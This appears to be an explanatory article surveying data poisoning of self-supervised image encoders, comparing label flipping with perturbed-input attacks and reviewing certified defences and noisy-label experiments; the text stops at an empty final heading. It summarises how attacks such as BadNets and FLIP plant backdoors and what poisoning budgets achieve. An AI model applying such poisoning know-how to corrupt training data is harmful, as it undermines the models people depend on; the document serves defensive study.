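# Self-supervised learning and data poisoning: flipped labels against perturbed inputs

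## What self-supervised learning learns from, and what an attacker can change

Self-supervised learning trains a machine-learning model without labels written by people. In supervised learning, every training example is a pair, such as a photograph and the word "cat", and the model learns to predict the word from the photograph. In self-supervised learning, the model gets only the photograph. The training program computes a target from it, such as a covered part of the image, and the model learns to predict that target. The main attraction is that unlabelled images are plentiful, while labelling them takes people a long time.

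In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model's training examples so that the trained model works badly or misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. One of the simplest methods is to give examples the wrong labels. Self-supervised learning has no such labels to falsify, so researchers have suggested that it escapes attacks of this kind. How much protection this gives depends on what the training uses and what an attacker can change.

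### From unlabelled data to a classifier

Training usually has two stages. The first is pretraining, in which a network learns from a large unlabelled collection by solving a pretext task. This is an artificial problem whose answer the training program can work out from the data, such as which way up a photograph is. The answers are rarely useful in themselves, but the training produces an encoder, a network that turns each input into a list of numbers called its features. In the second stage, an engineer freezes the encoder's weights and trains a small classifier on its features with a modest set of labelled examples. One encoder can serve many such classifiers.

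The simplest classifier for the job is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest total. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced probes as a tool for examining the separate layers of a network, and they are now a standard way to evaluate self-supervised encoders. A linear probe can do very little on its own, so a high score must come mostly from the features. A low score is harder to interpret, because the features can hold information that the probe misses. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), van den Oord, Li and Vinyals pretrained an encoder on speech without labels, then used a linear probe to tell apart 41 speech sounds. The probe got 64.6% right, while a classifier with one extra layer got 72.5% from the same features, not far from the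 74.6% of a fully supervised network. A fall in probe accuracy after an attack is therefore an imperfect measure of the damage.

Recent encoders of this type are very large. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe one with 6.7 billion parameters. They started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, used automatic clustering to select a varied 1.689 billion, and added other images, some from public research datasets. A person viewing one image a second would need more than fifty years to look through the clustered selection.

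### Guessing a rotation

Rotation prediction, which Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, proposed, is among the easiest pretext tasks to follow. The training program takes a photograph and makes four copies, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and keeps a note of which copy got which turn. For each copy the network outputs four probabilities, one per angle. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

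$$\text{loss}(X) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{y=1}^{4}\log F^{y}(X_y)$$

where $X_y$ is the photograph after turn number $y$ and $F^y$ is the probability that the network gives to that turn. Blind guessing puts a quarter on every angle and gives a loss of log 4, about 1.39.

Gidaris and colleagues argue that a network cannot predict an image's rotation well without learning about objects. To tell that a dog is upside down, it has to find the dog, recognise its parts and know how dogs usually appear in photographs. Quarter turns suit the task because people mostly take pictures upright, so the answer is rarely ambiguous, and because they need only flips and transpositions of the pixel grid, which leave no visible traces. Rescaling an image does leave traces, which a network could learn to detect instead of learning about objects.

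On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, a network whose first two blocks were trained on rotations alone and whose last block was trained with labels reached 91.16% accuracy. The same network trained with labels throughout reached 92.80%, and one whose first two blocks kept their random starting weights reached 72.50%.

The angle is technically a label, since the network is doing four-way classification, but the program generates it during training, after the data have arrived. An attacker who can edit only the dataset therefore can't edit the angle directly, because the dataset doesn't contain it.

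### Matching two views of one image

In contrastive learning, the encoder learns to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image and dissimilar features to different images. The best-known form is SimCLR, from *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020).

A training step begins with a batch of N images. The program randomly alters each image twice, giving 2N views. These alterations are called augmentations; SimCLR crops the image and enlarges the crop to full size, changes its colours and blurs it. The encoder turns each view into features, and a small additional network, the projection head, turns those features into a shorter vector z. Each view's correct match is the other view of the same image, and the remaining 2(N−1) views are wrong matches. After training, the engineer discards the projection head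 and keeps the encoder.

For a view i with partner j, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. The temperature τ is a constant that the engineer chooses. The fraction is in effect the probability that the model assigns to the right partner, so the loss is an ordinary classification loss for a multiple-choice question. Van den Oord and colleagues had named the general form InfoNCE two years earlier.

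Suppose a view has similarity 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 with each of two other images, and the temperature is 0.5. Dividing by the temperature gives 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The exponentials are about 6.05, 1.22 and 1.22, which sum to 8.49. The partner's share of the sum is 0.71, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that share, about 0.34. If all three similarities were equal, the loss would be log 3, about 1.10. With a temperature of 0.1, the original similarities would give a loss below 0.001, so the temperature determines how much a given gap in similarity affects the loss.

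The augmentations largely determine what the encoder learns. When Chen and colleagues used only one at a time, the network could identify matching views almost perfectly, but its features were still poor. They suspect that with cropping alone, the network relied on colour. Two crops of one photograph usually have a similar mix of colours, and that mix is enough to tell photographs apart, so the network can match the crops without learning much about their contents. Stronger colour changes raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered the accuracy of a supervised network from 77.0% to 75.7%. An easy pattern that lowers the training loss in this way is called a shortcut, and it can occur without an attacker.

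Contrastive learning is one of several current approaches. *Lifelong Representations* (Masip, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, 2026) also lists non-contrastive methods, which match views without using other images as wrong answers, and masked modelling, in which a network fills in hidden parts of an image. All these methods compute their targets from the data.

### What the attacker controls and what the attacker wants

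Label flipping changes the labels of some training examples and leaves the inputs alone. With two classes, a 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0. With more classes, the attacker substitutes any wrong class, at random or by design. This works against supervised learning because neural networks will memorise wrong labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which networks fitted completely random labels with no training error and then failed on test data.

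In input perturbation, the attacker alters the pictures, usually slightly, and leaves the labels unchanged. Researchers also call this clean-label poisoning. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, describes it as stealthier than label flipping because each poisoned example still matches its label. Checking labels against pictures therefore will not expose it.

An attacker may also add their own examples. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts both inserting and modifying data as data poisoning, and its description of label flipping includes newly generated examples with wrong labels. That broader usage can mislead in a discussion of self-supervised learning. Label flipping in the strict sense adds no inputs, but a newly generated example does, and an encoder will train on that input whatever its label.

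Attackers also differ in their goals. An availability attack, also called an indiscriminate or delusive attack, is meant to lower accuracy on all clean inputs. Other attackers want the model to make a single error, such as misclassifying a particular photograph, and otherwise work normally. In a backdoor attack, the model works normally unless an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger.

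Label flipping can be used for an availability attack, though NIST warns that this may require mislabelling a large share of the examples, whereas several can be enough to force one wrong answer. BadNets, a backdoor attack from 2017, changed both inputs and labels. It added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a target class, and the classifier then assigned other images with the patch to that class. Later backdoor attacks left the labels correct but typically needed more poisoned images.

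Studies of input perturbation need some limit on the attacker, who could otherwise replace the whole dataset with noise. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021), the altered input must lie within a distance ε of the original, called the perturbation budget, and the label must stay the same. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) follows a common convention and sets ε at 8/255 per pixel. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower any value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. That change is meant to be too small for a person to notice, but the attacker may shift all 3,072 values in a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture in a coordinated pattern.

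The attacker's budget includes how many images the attacker can change or add, as well as the size of each change. By default, He and colleagues let their attacker perturb every image in the training set, which is generous. For attacks that add examples, the usual measure is a share of the dataset, and *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) gives 3% as an example of a small share. Success with invisible changes to every image does not imply success with a few per cent of freely designed images, or vice versa.

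### The argument from missing labels

Label flipping cannot harm self-supervised pretraining, because pretraining uses only the inputs. The attack replaces some of the labels y in a dataset of pairs (x, y) and leaves every input x unchanged. Rotation angles and matching views both come from x, and neither loss includes y. With the same inputs and the same random choices, pretraining therefore produces the same encoder whether or not anyone has flipped the labels. Tao and colleagues, who later tested rotation prediction against perturbed inputs, write that self-supervised methods seem inherently resistant to poisoning attacks "that require mislabeling", because they learn without human-annotated labels.

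Pretraining without labels protects only the encoder from label flipping. A linear probe learns from labels, so an attacker who flips them can still spoil the classifier. The argument also needs more care when people write the training targets, as with image captions, or when the targets are part of the input, as with text.

The argument doesn't address the inputs, which a self-supervised learner uses both as examples and to produce its targets. Rotation prediction is a crude example. If an attacker uploads photographs upside down, no label has been flipped, but the program will record each photograph as turned by 0 degrees and train the network on a wrong answer. An attacker can therefore corrupt the targets by changing only the inputs, though a handful of upside-down photographs would hardly matter among millions of upright ones.

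The choice of inputs makes a large difference even without an attacker. In shorter trial runs for DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues pretrained one encoder on the raw pool of images and another on their curated mixture. Accuracy on iNaturalist, a benchmark for recognising plant and animal species, was 70.1% with the raw pool and 87.0% with the mixture. An attacker normally has far less influence over a dataset than a curator does, but *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) reviews a series of attacks on unlabelled training data and concludes that pretraining on such data is not inherently safe.

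## Proofs that flipped labels cannot reach features learned without labels

Pretraining without labels keeps flipped labels from affecting the encoder, but the classifier on top of it still learns from labels. Several groups have built classifiers that can provide a certificate for a prediction. The certificate proves that the prediction would have been the same if an attacker had changed up to r training labels in any way, where r can differ between predictions. This holds even if the attacker knows the whole training procedure and picks a different set of labels to flip for each test image. Certified accuracy at r flips is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and whose certificates cover at least r flips.

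All the methods below rely on some kind of vote among classifiers. If the winning label leads by a wide margin, an attacker has to change many classifiers' votes to change the result.

### Voting over randomly flipped labels

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) gave the first certificates of this kind. Randomized smoothing was already a defence against tampering with test inputs. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer. The paper puts the noise into the training labels instead. Suppose each training label is flipped independently with probability q, and a classifier trained on the result labels one test image. The smoothed classifier gives the answer that would win a majority over all possible sets of flips, weighted by their probability, and p is the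 majority's share of that vote.

Suppose an attacker has flipped r labels before the noise goes in. With enough noise, the random flips drown out the deliberate ones, and the noisy datasets look much the same as they would have without the attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, makes this exact. For r flips in a two-class problem it equals r(1−2q) log((1−q)/q), and the majority cannot change as long as this is at most −½ log(4p(1−p)). Rearranging gives the certificate:

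$$r \;\le\; \frac{-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big[4p(1-p)\big]}{(1-2q)\,\log\big[(1-q)/q\big]}$$

A majority share of 0.99 allows a divergence of about 1.61. At a flip rate of 0.4, each deliberate flip adds about 0.081, so the bound is 19.9 and the certificate covers 19 flips. At a flip rate of 0.1, a single flip adds 1.76, more than the allowed 1.61, so the certificate covers none. To certify 19 flips at that rate, the opposing share of the vote would have to fall below about 2.4 × 10⁻³⁰. A combinatorial calculation that takes more computation certifies roughly twice as many flips for the same majority.

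More noise also makes the imagined classifiers worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured this trade-off on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with 13,007 training images. At q = 0.3, certified accuracy was 94.0% against one flip and 40.9% against 2,000. At q = 0.475, it was 72.9% against one flip but 63.8% against 2,000. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score about 50% and be immune to any attack, so the 63.8% is less impressive than it looks. Still, when they attacked an undefended network with 2,000 flips, its accuracy fell to 0.65%.

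Nobody has to train the imagined classifiers, because the method uses linear classifiers fitted by least squares. The score of a test image x is then a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights

$$\alpha = X\left(X^\top X + \lambda I\right)^{-1} h(x)^\top$$

where X holds the features of the training images, h(x) holds those of the test image and λ is a constant that stabilises the calculation. The weights don't depend on the labels. Random flips therefore turn the score into a sum of independent random terms, and the Chernoff inequality, a standard bound on such sums, puts a guaranteed floor under p.

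The formula changes slightly for ten classes. At q = 0.12, the setting behind the main result on CIFAR-10, certifying 175 flips requires an opposing share of roughly 10⁻⁵⁵², which is too small to establish by sampling any feasible number of trial classifiers.

The calculation also requires features learned without the labels that the attacker can flip, because otherwise a flip would change the network's weights and the bound would no longer apply. For CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues used the contrastive method SimCLR and compressed its features to 128 numbers per image. For the full MNIST set of handwritten digits, they used independent component analysis, a classical statistical technique that ignores labels. For two-class image tasks, they mostly used networks trained with labels on other classes, and they assumed the attacker could not change those labels.

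With the SimCLR features, the smoothed classifier correctly classified half the CIFAR-10 test images and certified those predictions against 175 label flips, or 0.35% of the 50,000 labels. In a task separating dogs from fish with 1,800 training images, 23 flips chosen separately for each test image were enough to change more than 99% of an undefended network's predictions. The smoothed classifier kept a certified accuracy of 81.3% against 23 flips.

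### One classifier for each part of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) replaced the imagined classifiers with real ones. Its basic method, DPA, splits the training set into k non-overlapping parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a vote. A fixed rule assigns each image to a part based only on that image, using the sum of its pixel values in the paper's experiments. Adding or removing an image therefore changes only one part and at most one vote.

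The version for label flipping is called SS-DPA, for semi-supervised DPA. It works as follows:

1. Sort all the training images by their pixel values, ignoring the labels.
2. Deal them out in that order, like cards, into k parts.
3. Train one encoder on all the images without labels.
4. For each part, train a classifier on the encoder's features, using only the labels in that part.
5. Classify a test image by a vote of the k classifiers, with ties going to the class that has the lower number.

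A flipped label does not change the sorted order or the encoder, so it affects only one classifier. At worst, that classifier switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two votes. The certified number of flipped labels is therefore half the lead, rounded down, after a correction for ties.

Suppose 1,000 classifiers cast 640 votes for the winner, 200 for the runner-up, and the rest for other classes. The winner leads by 440 votes, so an attacker who switches 220 votes from the winner to the runner-up ties them at 420. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so the certificate is 220 flips if that class is the winner and 219 if it is the runner-up.

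The proof holds only if training is exactly repeatable, since otherwise a classifier's vote could change between runs without any attack. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the data before training and fix the random seeds. They also assume that no image occurs twice in the training set.

They trained their encoders with the two methods described earlier, using rotation prediction for MNIST and SimCLR for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They chose methods that use the unlabelled images only once, before training on any labels, because many other semi-supervised methods mix labelled and unlabelled images throughout training. With those methods, each of the k classifiers would have needed a run over the full dataset.

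On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 parts, SS-DPA correctly classified half the test images and certified them against 392 flips, more than double the 175 in the earlier result from Rosenfeld and colleagues. Its accuracy without an attack was 89.0%.

### Why good features lead to large certificates

A vote among k classifiers, each trained on a separate part of the data, can be certified against at most k/2 label flips. Certifying against more flips therefore requires more parts, which leaves fewer labels in each. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 classifier has 50 labelled images, about five per class. Such classifiers averaged 75.8% accuracy when trained on SimCLR features. Networks trained from scratch on parts of the same size averaged 23.2%, and their vote was 44.5% accurate, too low to certify half the test set against any number of flips.

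Label flips cannot change the self-supervised features in SS-DPA, and these features make a handful of labels enough to train a usable classifier.

Levine and Feizi tested the extreme case of this on the 1s and 7s. They grouped the unlabelled images into two clusters with a standard algorithm and gave each of the 13,007 classifiers a single labelled image, used only to identify which cluster was which. They classified 95.5% of the test images correctly, and each of those predictions was certified to withstand 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the training labels. When the images alone separate the classes this cleanly, as they do in few real tasks, an attacker has to corrupt nearly half the labels to swap the clusters' names.

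*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a general rule behind such results. If the most efficient learner needs n clean examples for an accurate prediction, then no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. The reasoning is that when one example in n is poisoned, a sample of n will usually contain a poisoned one. Wang and colleagues proved the rule for several simplified problems. In one, a perfect feature extractor has already grouped the inputs by class, and only the groups' labels are missing. With k classes, the learner needs on the order of k examples, and the attacker has to poison on the order of 1/k of the data.

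The rule remains a conjecture for real images, but an experiment is consistent with it. Wang and colleagues used stronger augmentations to train the classifiers in DPA, so that each reached the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about half the data. The researchers could then split the training data into twice as many parts, and the size of attack that DPA could certify against roughly doubled.

### Flipped labels and changed images compared

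Plain DPA allows the attacker to insert and delete whole training examples, including the images. Levine and Feizi reported both kinds of certificate on the same three datasets. The table gives the largest attack against which half the test images were correctly classified and certified, and, in brackets, the accuracy without an attack.

| Dataset | Training images | Label flips (SS-DPA) | Insertions or deletions (DPA) | Altered images (half the DPA figure) |
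|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 645 (93.9%) | 509 (93.4%) | 254 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 392 (89.0%) | 9 (70.2%) | 4 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 176 (95.8%) | 20 (89.2%) | 10 |

An altered image counts as two changes, because altering it in effect deletes the original and inserts a new version, and the two may fall in different parts. The nine changes certified on CIFAR-10 therefore cover only four altered images. Changing one pixel counts as much as replacing the whole image. The certificates in the table cover far too few changes to protect against an attacker who invisibly alters every training image, as He and colleagues assume in their work on contrastive learning.

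A certificate is a lower limit on what an attacker needs, so we can't conclude from these certificates that a changed image does forty times as much harm as a flipped label. Nobody has shown that ten inserted images would defeat the CIFAR-10 classifier. Much of the difference between the certificates comes from losing the shared encoder. If an attacker can change images, one bad image could affect every classifier through an encoder trained on all the images, and we could no longer argue that one change affects only one vote. DPA therefore trains each network from scratch on its own part of the data.

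The MNIST results fit this explanation, because handwritten digits are simple enough to learn from scratch with few examples. With 1,200 parts, classifiers averaged 77.0% accuracy without the shared features and 80.8% with them, and the two kinds of certificate are similar in size. On CIFAR-10, the shared features improve the individual classifiers far more, and the certificates for changed images are close to zero.

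Certified guarantees are even weaker on harder datasets. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) ran DPA on a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. They split the training set into between 3 and 16 parts. Even a unanimous vote of 16 classifiers can certify robustness to at most eight inserted or deleted images, or four altered ones.

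### Counting the flips that each classifier can withstand

SS-DPA assumes that a single flipped label is enough to switch a classifier's vote. This is plausible for a classifier trained on 50 labels, but far too pessimistic for one trained on 5,000. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assumption with a calculation. Its method, EnsembleCert, works out how many flips it would take to switch each classifier to each of the other classes, then finds the combination of switches that would overturn the vote with the fewest flips. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items by weight and value, and a computer can solve it here in time that grows with the square of the number of parts.

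Suppose ten classifiers vote nine to one, and switching any one of them takes 50 label flips. To change the result, an attacker has to switch four or five votes, depending on the tie rule. SS-DPA assumes that one flip can switch a vote, so it would certify three or four flips. EnsembleCert would use the actual figure of 50 flips per vote and certify 199 or 249.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate the number of flips for each classifier using an idealised neural network with infinitely wide layers. Training such a network is equivalent to a simpler method whose prediction, under the settings they choose, is a weighted sum of the training labels. As in the work of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the weights depend only on the inputs. With two classes, the attacker's best plan is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current answer, one at a time, until the answer changes. The number of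 flips this takes is the exact minimum for the idealised network. For a real network it is an approximation that improves with width.

On CIFAR-10, using the SimCLR encoder that Levine and Feizi trained, the median certificate was 219 flips with ten parts and 173 with a thousand, which is about the same as the older way of counting gave. The paper's headline gain of up to 26.5% comes from this difference. It compares two ensembles of the same kind of classifier, and 219 is well below the 392 that Levine and Feizi obtained with other classifiers. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also take their median over correctly classified images only, which can only raise it.

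Splitting the data among many classifiers may be unnecessary. A single very wide network trained on all the CIFAR-10 labels still had some certified accuracy with about 1,000 labels flipped, or 2% of the training set. A vote of 1,000 classifiers cannot certify anything beyond 500 flips under the older counting argument.

### The inputs that the proofs take on trust

Mohgaonkar and colleagues explain that one encoder can serve every part because "the unlabeled data is trustworthy". Levine and Feizi state the same premise. The proofs are sound because this premise is part of the definition of label flipping, but they do not test whether it holds for a given dataset.

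Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in the notation of *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. They divide a dataset into a set known to be clean and a set that may be poisoned, and their certificate covers changes to the second set only. In SS-DPA, all the training images belong to the first set and only the labels belong to the second. Gosch and colleagues work with graphs, which are networks of linked items. Their attacker may change the labels and the links, while the description attached to each item stays in the trusted set. For images, they cite the 392 flips on CIFAR-10 to show what partitioning can achieve.

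Altering one image breaks the proof for SS-DPA in two places. The image may move to a new position in the sorted list, which shifts every image between its old and new positions by one place, into a different part. The encoder also trains on the altered image, and all the classifiers use the encoder's features. These changes may do little harm in practice, but the certificate no longer limits the damage, and researchers have since built attacks that exploit this gap.

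Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their method is also a certified defence against images that are correctly labelled but perturbed. They reason that moving an image's features away from its label is equivalent to moving the label away from the features. Suppose an attacker perturbs a picture of a dog until its features resemble those of a fish, but keeps the label "dog". The classifier then trains on fish-like features labelled "dog", much as if someone had flipped the label of a fish.

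The equivalence holds only in part, even if the attacker cannot influence the encoder. If the number of perturbed pictures is within the certificate's limit, the certificate guarantees that relabelling them as fish would not change the prediction. But the relabelled dataset still contains the perturbed pictures. In the original dataset, those pictures had dog-like features, and the weights α, which depend on the features, were different. The certificate therefore does not guarantee the same prediction as the original dataset would give.

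The argument fails more badly if the encoder has trained on the perturbed pictures, because one altered picture can then change the features of many others, including the test image, and so no longer corresponds to one flipped label. The encoder had done so in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where SimCLR learned from the training images themselves. Adding noise to inputs or features would be the more direct way to certify against changed images, and Rosenfeld and colleagues list it as future work. Early results from this approach were modest. Levine and Feizi report that one such method certified a total distortion of at most 2 pixels across the whole training set of 13,007 images of 1s and 7s.

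Other proofs show that an encoder outside the attacker's reach helps a great deal. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2022) used CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI had trained on 400 million images and their captions from the internet. It assumed that the attacker could add, delete or modify labelled examples in the smaller dataset used to train the classifier, but could not alter CLIP.

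One of their defences was bagging, which trains 1,000 classifiers on random samples of the data and takes a vote. On CIFAR-10, the average certificate for a correctly classified image was 20.7 examples with networks trained from scratch and 359.0 with linear probes on CLIP. Accuracy without an attack was also higher with the linear probes, at 90.7% compared with 56.6%. These certificates are probabilistic, with a stated error rate of one in a thousand.

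The other defence was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the labels of the training images whose features are closest to those of the test image. With CLIP features, its average certificate was 929.4 examples, at an accuracy of 86.5%. Because the encoder is fixed, tampering with one training image changes only that image's features and can affect at most two of the neighbours.

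These averages are not strictly comparable with the medians in the table, but they are in the hundreds, while DPA's figure is nine. Most of the gap between flipped labels and changed images on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to depend on whether the attacker can poison the encoder's training data. Liu and colleagues assume a clean encoder and do not count the 400 million pretraining examples. They note that attackers can also poison pretrained encoders, but consider that problem outside the scope of their work.

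## Experiments with wrong labels: how much self-supervised pretraining helps

Certificates don't show how accurate a classifier will be when a large share of its labels are wrong. Most of the certificates above also depend on a frozen encoder, but engineers often fine-tune the encoder, adjusting its weights during the labelled stage. Wrong labels can then affect the encoder too.

### Random errors and human errors

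*Pre-Train To Gain* (Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth, 2025) compared two ways of training the same network on a dataset with wrong labels. The first was ordinary supervised training from random starting weights, for ten passes over the data. The second began with 100 passes over the same images without their labels, using either SimCLR or a non-contrastive method called Barlow Twins. The same ten passes of supervised training followed, and these could change all the network's weights. The researchers created the errors by giving randomly chosen training images a random incorrect class. The test labels stayed correct.

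The table gives test accuracy for each share of wrong training labels.

| Dataset and pretraining | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, none | 83.3% | 80.4% | 73.0% | 59.5% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 88.6% | 86.5% | 82.8% | 77.5% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Barlow Twins | 88.0% | 85.1% | 81.7% | 74.9% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-100, none | 56.2% | 50.0% | 41.4% | 27.4% | 9.7% |
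| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 59.4% | 55.2% | 50.4% | 41.8% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-100, Barlow Twins | 62.8% | 58.1% | 53.1% | 45.3% | 30.9% |

On CIFAR-10, SimCLR pretraining added about 5 points of accuracy when all the labels were correct and about 30 when 80% were wrong, so some of the benefit is unrelated to wrong labels. The pretrained network also trained for far longer, but extra supervised training did not replace pretraining. When Szczecina and colleagues gave both networks 100 supervised passes on CIFAR-100 with 60% wrong labels, the accuracy of the network without pretraining peaked and then fell quickly as it memorised the errors. The pretrained network also overfitted, but more slowly.

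Random errors leave a good deal of information in the labels, even at an error rate of 80%. With ten classes, 20% of the pictures of cats still have the label "cat", while each of the nine wrong labels appears on only about 9%. A network that can already group similar pictures has a fair chance of finding the right label for each group.

Human errors are less evenly spread than random ones, and pretraining helped less with them. On a version of CIFAR-10 where human annotators got about 40% of the labels wrong, SimCLR raised accuracy from 72.7% to 78.7%, a gain of 6 points, compared with nearly 10 for random errors at the same rate. (This test used 50 pretraining passes instead of 100, but most of the benefit came within the first 50.) Pretraining also helped on Clothing-1M, which has about a million images whose labels were gathered automatically from the web and are roughly 40% wrong.

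The choice of pretraining images also matters. With 80% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, a network that started from standard ImageNet weights reached only 33.7% accuracy. That comparison changes both the images and the pretraining method, so it can't separate their effects. A test on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, separates them better. With 40% wrong labels, a network trained from scratch reached 83.2%. One that started from published DINOv2 weights, which come from self-supervised training on other images, reached 92.9%, and one pretrained with the DINOv2 method on EuroSAT itself reached 94.2%. Most of the gain therefore didn't require pretraining on the target images. When target images are scarce, pretraining on them alone can be worse. On a segmentation dataset of about 1,500 images, ImageNet weights did much better.

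### Why the true labels win

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, offer a mathematical explanation. They analyze a matrix F in which each row holds the features of one training image. Singular value decomposition splits F into patterns across the images, each with a singular value that measures its strength. Xue and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, contrastive learning produces a few strong patterns that line up with the true classes, while all the others are weak.

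The assumptions are about subclasses, such as apples and oranges within the class "fruit". For any two augmented images, let w be the probability that augmenting one randomly chosen original produces both.

- **Compact subclasses:** Take one augmented image and any two others from its subclass. The values of w that link it to those two differ by a factor of at most 1 + δ, where δ is small.
- **Distinguishable subclasses:** The value of w for a pair from different subclasses is at most ξ times its value for a pair from the same subclass, where ξ is small.

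Roughly, augmentation should make examples of the same subclass look more alike without making different subclasses look alike. When it does, F has one large singular value for each subclass, and the remaining singular values have a sum on the order of √δ + ξ.

Now fit a linear probe to the observed labels Ŷ by least squares, with a penalty β on large weights. Its outputs on the training images are

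$$F\hat{W} = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\beta}\; u_i u_i^\top \hat{Y}$$

where $u_i$ is pattern number i and $\sigma_i$ is its singular value. The product $u_i u_i^\top \hat{Y}$ is the part of the labels that follows that pattern, and the fraction in front is how much of it the probe reproduces. With β = 0.1, the probe reproduces 91% of a pattern with σ² = 1 but only 1% of a pattern with σ² = 0.001. The true labels mostly follow the strong patterns, so the probe learns them. Independent random errors are spread over as many directions as there are images. With 100 subclasses and 50,000 images, only about 0.2% of the noise, measured by its squared size, falls on the strong patterns. A probe that learns in small steps also picks up the strong patterns first, so it fits the true labels before the wrong ones.

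In the ideal case, δ and ξ are both zero. All the images in a subclass then have identical features, and the probe gives every one of them the subclass's most common label. If the subclasses are equal in size and the errors affect them equally, the true class wins as long as the share of wrong labels α satisfies

$$\alpha < \frac{1}{1+c}$$

where c is the largest share of a subclass's wrong labels that name the same wrong class. For ten classes and evenly spread errors, c is 1/9 and the limit is 90%. If all the wrong labels in a subclass agree with one another, c is 1 and the limit falls to 50%.

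Real features fall well short of this ideal, as the 57.2% accuracy at an error rate of 80% shows. The theorem also applies to a perfectly trained encoder with a linear probe on top, while Szczecina and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network. In experiments on fine-tuning, Xue and colleagues found that pretraining hardly improved how well the network's strongest directions of change lined up with the true classes. But it greatly weakened the minor directions, through which a network memorises errors, and this delays the memorising without preventing it.

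Methods designed for wrong labels can still improve accuracy after self-supervised pretraining. On CIFAR-10 with 80% random label errors, SimCLR pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning reached 72.0% accuracy. ELR, a training method that holds the network to its own early predictions, reached 69.5% without pretraining and 77.7% with it. With 40% class-dependent errors, pretraining with ordinary fine-tuning reached 83.5%, ELR without pretraining reached 86.6%, and ELR with pretraining reached 89.7%.

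Freezing the encoder doesn't stop the classifier from memorising errors either. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, trained linear probes on frozen features from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With one encoder, 40% wrong labels cut accuracy from 88.8% to 49.0%. Keeping only the roughly 60 of 1,280 feature directions along which the images varied most brought accuracy back to 85.0%. Tuning the penalty on large weights worked slightly better. These encoders had learned from labelled ImageNet pictures, so the result is only indirect evidence about self-supervised features, but it fits the explanation that the information about classes was in the leading directions and the probe used the others to fit errors.

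### Flips that an attacker chooses

Random label errors tend to cancel out, but an attacker can prevent this by concentrating the errors. In the ideal case of 100 equal subclasses, an attacker who gives just over half the images in one subclass the same wrong label changes the answer for the whole subclass. This requires flipping about 0.5% of the labels in the dataset. The high error rates in the table above therefore don't show how many chosen flips a classifier can tolerate.

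*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) presents FLIP, a method that plants a backdoor by changing only carefully chosen labels, so the trigger never has to appear in a training image. With 2% of the CIFAR-10 labels changed, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time and lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images by only 1.8 points. Random errors at ten times that rate lowered the accuracy of Szczecina and colleagues' unpretrained network by about 3 points and planted no backdoor. If the encoder is trained without labels and then frozen, any such backdoor has to be in the final classifier.

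### A backdoor defence that sets the labels aside

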